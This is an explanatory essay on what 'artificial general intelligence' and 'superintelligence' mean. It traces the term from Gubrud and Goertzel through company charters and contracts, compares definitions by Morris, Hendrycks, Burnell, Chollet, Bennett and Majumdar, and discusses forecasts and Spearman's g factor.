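# What artificial general intelligence means, and whether intelligence can be put on a scale that reaches superintelligence

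## What AGI and superintelligence are meant to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks, and people usually judge such a system against human performance. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, means an AI system that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. These working definitions leave room for dispute about which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, and how far a superintelligence must exceed them.

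Both terms nevertheless have practical uses. Research groups name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict dates for it, and government strategies refer to it. For some years, a contract between the AI company OpenAI and its investor Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on AGI. But no definition is generally accepted. In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, while pioneers of the field, looking at the same system, said that it had not.

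### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft conference paper about arms races rather than AI research. Gubrud was worried about a war economy that could run and expand without people, so he defined AGI partly by its ability to replace them. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in practically any industrial or military role, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain. He also expected that a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would never tire and a manufacturer could copy it without twenty years of schooling.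 The first definition therefore included both human-level and superhuman systems, and people have had trouble separating the two ideas since.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's 1997 paper, and a second group later came up with the term independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and his fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel dropped that title as too provocative because specialised AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he later told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the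 phrase in 1997. Legg recalls that the response was roughly to ask Gubrud who he was, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it made everyone else's work "weak AI", which seemed an unfair label for a program that could beat a chess champion, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of echoing psychology's g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel, who did most to spread the new term, still had doubts about all three of its words. He wrote that "artificial" did not quite fit because the aim was not just to build tools, that no real system will ever be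 totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and control itself autonomously. They also gave it worries and feelings of its own, which most later definitions leave out. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that solving many small problems separately would contribute much less to building a general intelligence than most of the field assumed, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation often differs from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

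That claim was contested from the start. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She adds that many narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. The broadest systems now available came from training on a single, narrow-looking task, predicting text, which few people on either side of the dispute had expected to be the route.

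### From research banner to company milestone

For its first decade, AGI was a small community's name for its field. Goertzel and his associate Bruce Klein held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which about forty researchers attended. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal in 2009. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many researchers had AGI ambitions but hid them to protect their reputations. He and Pennachin complained in their chapter that colleagues treated the subject like perpetual motion. In an August 2010 talk, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's other well-known founder, hesitated before saying "AGI" to name what he wanted to build, according to a profile that SPE, an engineers' society, republished.

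Goertzel deliberately kept the early conferences neutral about how to build AGI so that people with incompatible theories could meet under one name, which meant the name had to stay loose. He also openly said that one of his main aims was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term lacks a precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever claims to be building it. They have a point, and Goertzel's account suggests that the term has been used for fundraising since the community began. But a loose term that helps raise money can still refer to a real research aim.

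The use of the term changed when companies adopted AGI as a product they would deliver. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Once AGI was a product rather than an open-ended research programme, somebody could announce its completion. Huxiu says the term began as a name, then became a promise, then a contract clause, and is now a slogan. In September 2026, a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

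The meaning of AGI has since changed in two ways: it covers a narrower range of tasks, and it often implies a higher level of ability. Mitchell notes that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions lost their connection with the physical world, until AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer connected to the internet. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* similarly defines it as an AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs. Such definitions no longer cover Gubrud's examples of the mine and the aeroplane. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, many people have lately merged generality with superhuman ability, so they often use AGI to mean what the pioneers would have called superintelligence. A system could therefore meet the older standard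 and miss the newer one, or the other way round.

### Models, chains of thought, benchmarks and harnesses

Most current arguments about AGI concern language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers this training task special because predicting well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and because there is no fixed limit to the things one can ask the resulting model to do. He therefore thinks AGI arrived with language models several years ago. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

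Many models work through a problem in stages by writing intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Since each new token depends on the ones before it, a longer chain gives the model more sequential steps to work on a problem, much as scratch paper does for a person doing long division.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is evidence about those tasks, and inferring a general ability from it requires an argument. Mitchell warns about exams designed for people, such as the bar exam. A person who passes can probably do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may have learned from similar questions in training, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether it did that or has the broader ability.

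A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it tasks, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can change the score a lot. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September announcements, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who asks how intelligent a model is therefore has to say first how much of the harness, if any, counts as part of the model.

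### Ambiguous, vague, untestable

People often complain that AGI is "ill-defined", which runs together several faults that need different repairs.

Computer scientist Pei Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), separates four readings of the "G" in AGI. It may refer to a system that can solve all problems (a reading critics attack and no researcher holds), one that can solve all problems humans can solve, one that can solve all problems a computer can solve in principle, or one that can at least try any problem that can be represented to it. Two people may agree on every fact about a machine but disagree about whether it is AGI because they use different readings. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text from the US Marine Corps University, treats superintelligence and AGI as two names for the same thing. Writers can easily avoid confusion over either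 term by stating which meaning they intend.

Even if everyone agreed on what AGI means, the term would still be vague. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary, like "tall". If AGI were defined by the problems humans can solve, there would still be no particular number of problems at which a system became AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on even the year. Wang notes that some researchers regard the vagueness as a feature and argue that AGI is already here. Vague terms are still usable in clear cases, such as saying that a pocket calculator is not AGI. In borderline cases somebody has to choose a cut-off, and the choice will be partly arbitrary.

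Only claims can be untestable, not words, and a claim is untestable if no observation would count against it. Wang quotes a formula that he and Goertzel gave in 2007, that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This is reasonable as a statement of ambition, but as a claim about a finished machine it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on a lack of proper experience. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* mentions a milder and more common problem, that no test is universally accepted, so claims are hard to verify. A speaker can avoid this problem by naming a test in advance and accepting the result. According to the AGI Society, neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, specified a definition, test or threshold when they said in September that AGI was here.

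### Who needs a definition, and for what

How much each of these faults matters depends on who is using the word. Vagueness matters little to researchers, who mainly need a direction and don't have to decide on a given day whether the goal has been reached. Ambiguity matters more to them because, as Wang observes, the objectives that share the AGI label call for different methods, and the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach the others.

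Forecasters, by contrast, need an event that strangers can later agree did or did not happen by a certain date. If Altman's remark is right, the term "AGI" alone doesn't give them one. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a definition closer to what they need, which is AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that take several months. But "automates" could mean either that the system can do the work or that employers have actually handed it over, and those might happen years apart.

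Parties to a contract that depends on AGI need a trigger and someone with the authority to decide when it has been met, because each side may profit from the opposite interpretation. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's board could once end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring AGI, but the agreement never made clear what AGI was, and in April 2026 the companies replaced such triggers with fixed dates. A crude figure can serve contracting parties better than a thoughtful definition. METR's overview lists one proposal that equates AGI with $100 billion in profits, which is a poor description of intelligence but one that an accountant can check.

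A regulator has to bind people who never agreed to the definition and who may gain by falling outside it. The rule must make clear which systems it covers, preferably before anyone deploys them, and who is responsible for what they do. Mitchell points out that changing the definition could change how a policy applies. Wang thinks a regulation that fits all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible", so a legislator has to pick one or regulate something easier to measure.

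### The two questions underneath

A careful definition of "AGI" or "superintelligence" can settle which meaning a speaker intends and where the cut-off lies, but two questions remain about whether anything in the world fits the definition.

One question is what property "general intelligence" refers to. It might be a single ability used in many tasks, as the term's resemblance to "g factor" suggests, a bundle of separate abilities that happen to occur together in people, or only a summary of results on whatever tasks somebody chose to include. Pennachin and Goertzel already cautioned that human intelligence is "not all that general", because people are quick at vision, language and social life, for which evolution equipped them, but slow at much else.

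The other question is whether that property comes in amounts, and in amounts large enough to give "super" a meaning. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as two independent dimensions. A calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told him, and the pioneers took it for granted that machines would pass it. Calling the human level a point assumes that intelligence can be placed on a scale. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made the same assumption when he estimated that the company had come 80% of the way to AGI, an estimate Huxiu reports from the same weeks as Brockman's announcement. Whether that percentage is a definite quantity, as it would be for a distance, depends on what is being counted.

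## Choosing what a definition of AGI counts

The meaning of an estimate such as Chen's 80% depends on what its definition of AGI counts. Some definitions count the paid work a system could take over. Others count the tasks it performs at a given human level or the mental abilities it shares with people, or measure how efficiently it learns something new. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the best-known definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about AI systems will not by itself reconcile them.

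### Economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that work leaves records. Employers know what they pay for a task and can see whether a machine does it better, so nobody has to settle what intelligence is first. The words "highly autonomous" exclude a tool that is useful only while a skilled person steers it.

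The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by wages or by hours. A system that outperformed people at every desk job might cover most of the wages in a rich country but a minority of the hours people work worldwide. Once machines do a task cheaply, it also loses much of its market value, so "economically valuable work" tends to shrink towards the work machines still do badly. The plural "systems" leaves open whether a thousand specialised programs could qualify together, though few people would call such a collection generally intelligent.

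In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) leave economic value out of their definition for a related reason. A narrow product such as the iPhone can bring in billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

The charter's wording is easy to turn into a different claim. In April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition and then summarised it as making machines smarter than people, which is a claim about intelligence rather than economic value. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but does not define AGI.

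### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how a system compares with people on a given task. The other is generality, or "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

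The performance levels begin with no AI, followed by "Emerging". A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, ranks as Virtuoso, but only as a narrow system. The general-purpose systems of 2024 ranked only as "Emerging AGI", according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). Aguilera Briones notes that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level.

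This grid resolves some disputes, because people who disagree about whether a chatbot "is AGI" may still put it in the same cell. The grid also places human-level and superhuman systems on one axis. But that axis is measured in human percentiles, so it cannot show degrees of superintelligence among systems that outperform everyone.

The grid defines breadth much less precisely than performance. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts, "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but the description doesn't list the tasks or weight them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as narrow or general. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters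 and how varied those tasks are.

The percentiles compare a system with "skilled adults", a group that is hard to define. The term presumably means translators when the task is translation and accountants when it is bookkeeping. A Competent AGI would then match the median practitioner of most trades at once, which no single person does.

### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one kind of person. They define AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To say what that involves, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and adapt the tests to machines. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from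 2025:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
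| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and exact wording | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, writing, reactions and comparisons | 3 | 3 |
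| Total | | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the figures do not describe the current state of the art, but they do show what a profile adds to a single benchmark. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that people would normally expect only in a patient with amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a user can paste an entire codebase into every prompt and not notice that the model remembers nothing from last week. They think this workaround fails when a job depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

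The total is less informative than the profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area makes up for a complete lack of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. The system earns nine points towards AGI for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

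Other weights give very different totals. If only the first four abilities in the table counted, GPT-5 would score 90% and GPT-4 45%. If a system scored only as high as its weakest ability, both would score zero. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, but the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI depends on the weights. The smaller skills that make up the ten abilities are often weighted unequally, with four points for recognising speech and only one for planning.

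Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices, warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also say that 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the tests, rather than somebody with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. They also chose which abilities to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen.

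Hendrycks had taken a different position seven months earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Schmidt and Wang (2025). The paper called the term AGI "not very useful" and wanted policy to depend on three specific capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. A better definition of AGI does not remove that objection, because none of the ten abilities is dangerous in itself, and a system could acquire one of the three dangerous capabilities while still scoring zero on memory.

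*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a second profile, which differs from the first mainly in how it involves people. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. It also includes two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition, making ten in all.

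In Burnell and colleagues' procedure, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, for each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues include the human sample because they think earlier proposals lack solid comparisons with human performance.

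The two lists differ on what they count as part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score to speed. Burnell and colleagues want speed reported separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues also include control of a body or robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they are measuring a mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

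Tools complicate both. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including whatever is built into it, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge a drawback: improving a model's harness then counts as making the model more intelligent, much as if giving a person a calculator made the person more intelligent. A system that looks up historical events online during a memory test is not showing its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

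Their framework is still a plan for measurement. Its example profiles describe hypothetical systems, it has no weights and no pass mark for AGI, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten, so such a system would be unusual if compared with whole people instead of one faculty at a time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but it could approach half only if every faculty ranked people in nearly the same order.

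### Learning and adaptation

The definitions so far mostly count what a system can do when it is tested. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) considers this a mistake, because skill is only the product of intelligence. A developer who knows the task in advance can give a system skill at it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data, and neither method shows that the system could handle other tasks.

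Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". The measure depends on how much skill a system gains over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test departs from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. A test of skill would rank them equal, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent.

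Chollet also insists that the range of tasks must be stated. People find their way easily in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four, so human intelligence is specialised too. He concludes that AGI in an absolute sense is an unsound goal, and that "general" AI can only sensibly mean AI about as general as humans. His tests would use only knowledge he believes people are born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and would avoid language and other learned knowledge. The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from this work.

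A definition based on learning makes it harder to mistake memorised answers for ability, but it is difficult to apply to a language model. Chollet writes that nobody should use a test based on such a definition on an AI system with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. The test is therefore invalid for a language model if its training on text counts as prior knowledge. If that training counts as experience instead, the tester has to work out how much of it was relevant to each puzzle.

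Intelligence also involves more than learning quickly. One of the speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. For some purposes, efficiency is the wrong thing to count. A regulator worried about a system that can design a pathogen has no reason to care how many examples the system needed to learn to do this.

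Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also makes adaptation central but objects to measuring it in software alone, because the same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result. Bennett therefore compares whole systems. System A is more adaptable than system B if it completes every task that B completes and others besides. Using fewer examples and less energy also counts as being more adaptable. He defines an AGI as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist" and can plan and carry out useful experiments.

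This comparison needs no weights, because a system that can do everything another can, and more, ranks higher however one values the tasks. But it often cannot rank two systems. GPT-5 could do calculus that many adults cannot, but it could not remember yesterday's conversation, as most adults can, so neither can do everything the other can. The scientist is also an odd standard for *general* intelligence, since most people have never designed a useful experiment, and it is unclear whether an AI would need a laboratory to show that it could design one.

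### Four things a claim has to state

Aguilera Briones used several of these families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only where the definition was about task performance. It failed under the definitions based on levels, ability profiles and learning, and could not be judged under the economic definition because there was no evidence about the replacement of labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exact results deserve limited weight, but some disagreement is to be expected among definitions that count different things.

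Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint by a single author, offers a general explanation. He argues that the sentence "this system is AGI" is undefined until the speaker states four things:

- the task family, which is the set of tasks that count at all;
- the task distribution, which sets how often each task comes up and so how much weight it carries;
- the performance measure, which turns an attempt into a score;
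- the resource budget, which limits computing power, memory, practice attempts, time and tools.

He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), meaning that agent A is AGI given task family T, distribution μ, performance measure Π and budget B. His first condition is breadth. On a task drawn at random from μ, the agent must score at least θ, the pass mark, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the tester tolerates. If δ is 0.05, the agent has to pass at least 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they occur. The pass mark and the tolerated failure rate are also choices, so the four items in his notation are the minimum a definition must specify.

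Eight more conditions follow, including adaptation, transfer from earlier tasks, robustness, and calibrated confidence in the agent's own success. One requires the agent's average score to rise by a fixed amount when it has tools, and another requires a similar gain from earlier practice. Taken literally, these two conditions would strangely exclude a system that already solved everything perfectly without tools or practice, because its score could not rise. Majumdar's four items are more useful as a checklist than his full set of conditions is as a definition.

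He applies the checklist to three popular slogans. He thinks "human-level" fails because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because humans are not general in any formal sense, since they are bad at large-scale arithmetic and good at whatever their surroundings prepared them for. The first objection is a good one when the phrase doesn't specify which people, but a tester can answer it by choosing a sample, as Burnell and colleagues do. The second applies only to people who take "general" to mean universal. Chollet also starts from the fact that human intelligence is specialised, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that human tasks are the only range on which anyone can currently measure general intelligence meaningfully.

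If AGI is defined as a system that solves any problem, no algorithm can qualify, because some problems, such as predicting for every possible program whether it will ever stop running, cannot be solved by any algorithm. If the definition is restricted to problems that the system can solve, its meaning depends entirely on that restriction. This objection is correct, but according to Wang, no researcher holds the position it refutes.

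The third slogan, "can learn anything", conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. A system can still be good at learning real-world tasks, which are nothing like a uniform sample of those problems, but anyone who uses the slogan has to say which tasks they mean.

Majumdar proves that generality is relative by considering any agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent passes a test made up entirely of the first task and fails one made up entirely of the second. No one would use either test, however, and some systems, such as a pocket calculator, fail under every reasonable weighting of tasks. Speakers therefore do not always need to specify one exact distribution of tasks, and Majumdar lets them name a class of distributions instead. Specifying the distribution or class matters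 most for uneven systems, which pass under some reasonable weightings and fail under others.

He overstates how fragile the verdict is. He claims in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes to the task distribution can remove an agent's AGI status, but the theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. If the tester tolerates 5% failures and the agent has none, more than 5% of the test must shift to tasks it fails before it loses that status. Only an agent already close to the limit can lose it through a tiny change. There is a related proof that robustness is impossible if some alteration harms performance on any share of tasks, but it works only if the tester tolerates no failures.

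### Whether anyone can certify AGI

One of Majumdar's results is that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (never approving a system that is not AGI) and completely (never missing one that is). He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Being AGI, on his definition, is a property of this kind.

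Even if the proof holds, it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program anybody could write. A procedure that approved some systems correctly and returned "don't know" for the rest would not contradict the theorem.

The resource budget is a more serious problem for the proof. Rice's theorem depends on programs being allowed to run forever. If the tasks form a finite list and each has a time limit, a tester can run any candidate on every task until its time expires and count the passes. The question then has a computable answer, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Majumdar himself insists on a budget, so his theorem does not cover most of the practical cases he wants people to specify.

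Statistical testing also remains possible. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks independently from the stated distribution and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The result is good evidence, though not proof, that the system meets the standard, and evidence that a medicine is safe also falls short of proof. The evidence depends on sampling randomly from the right tasks and on the system behaving in use as it does in the test. Majumdar shows separately that no finite test can establish whether a system meets the standard for every task distribution at once, which is a good reason to name the distribution first.

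The same distinction weakens his conclusion about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds another. He calls this "ill-posed" if the system must certify its own generality. But a system could test each successor on a sample of tasks and keep the better one, as human developers do, without fully certifying the generality of any of them.

### The definitions with their blanks

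The table applies Majumdar's four items to the definitions above. "Blank" means a tester would have to supply the item before giving a verdict.

| Definition | Task family | Task distribution | Performance measure | Resource budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work, with no list | Blank: "most" could refer to hours, wages or jobs | Better than humans; which humans is blank | Blank |
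| Morris and colleagues | Wide range of non-physical tasks, with no list | Blank: "most tasks" | Percentile of skilled adults; 50th for Competent | Blank |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten abilities | 10% for each ability, with unequal weights inside most of them | Points for tasks solved; 100% is AGI | Mostly blank, though speed earns points |
| Burnell and colleagues | Tests of ten faculties, many still to be built | Blank across faculties, since there is no total | Percentile of a sample of adults; the pass mark is blank | Same tools and conditions as people; amounts are blank |
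| Chollet | Tasks within human reach that need only innate knowledge | Depends on which range of tasks somebody values | Skill gained, allowing for prior knowledge, experience and difficulty | Limits on knowledge and experience; computing power is blank |
| Bennett | Whatever a human scientist can adapt to, with no list | Not needed if one system can do all that the other can | Completes the task or does not | Limited in principle; amounts are blank |

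No row is complete, though Hendrycks and colleagues come closest on weights, Burnell and colleagues on the human comparison, and Chollet on experience. The budget column is the emptiest, which is a problem because more money and time can improve a system's performance. Several of these definitions may give the same mark to a system that solves a problem on the first try and one that needs a thousand attempts.

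Some criteria are left unspecified on purpose. Burnell and colleagues, for example, set no pass mark because they want a profile that diagnoses a system's weaknesses, and a pass mark would add little to that. The missing criteria become a problem when somebody uses the definition to announce that AGI has arrived, because that person can then choose them after seeing the results.

### Forecasts for different definitions

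Majumdar calls AGI timelines a category error unless the forecaster states the tasks and the method of evaluation. Many forecasting questions do specify an event, and the forecast date depends on which event they specify. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has to meet stricter criteria.

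A more demanding standard gives a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer, published in June 2026, was 2050. That figure assumes such AI arrives before 2100, so allowing for a later arrival, or none, would push the median later still. The gap between this forecast and the Metaculus one can't be attributed entirely to the wording, because the forecasters are different people and the experts may expect slower progress than Metaculus users do.

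Expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites show a wider gap between the dates forecast for two closely related events. The median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the difference may come from employers taking time to hand work over to machines that can already do it. But jobs are made up of tasks, and 69 years is a long time to delay using machines that are already better and cheaper. The respondents probably did not derive both dates from one settled forecast, and at least some of the gap is likely to be a reaction to how the questions were worded.

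## Checking whether general intelligence is one ability

Hendrycks and colleagues combine ten ability scores into one total, which makes more sense if the abilities have something in common. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether they do.

### Spearman's correlations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it across many kinds of test and many populations. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between varied cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly. Spearman proposed that a single underlying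 quantity, which he called g, explained the pattern.

To estimate g, psychologists use factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain a table of correlations. The correlations in the table below are made up, but their average of 0.47 is close to the average found in humans.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
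| Reading | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Algebra | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among people. If each test counts as one unit of variation, this table contains four units. Each test has the same set of correlations with the others, so the best weights are equal, and the size of the first component is the sum of any row, 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.4 units, or 60% of the total. The next component compares people's verbal scores with their numerical ones and accounts for 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8 units, or 20%. Differences within each pair of tests account for the remaining 20%.

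The 60% means that one number summarises these people's results fairly well, and that someone who knows a person's overall score can make a decent guess at the separate ones. But the figure depends partly on the method. Principal components include variation specific to a single test, so the first component would account for 25% of the variation even if the four tests were completely unrelated. In a factor model that separates this out, only 40% of the variation in the same table would come from a general factor, 20% from verbal and numerical abilities, and 40% from the individual tests. Percentages from studies that use different methods are therefore not directly comparable.

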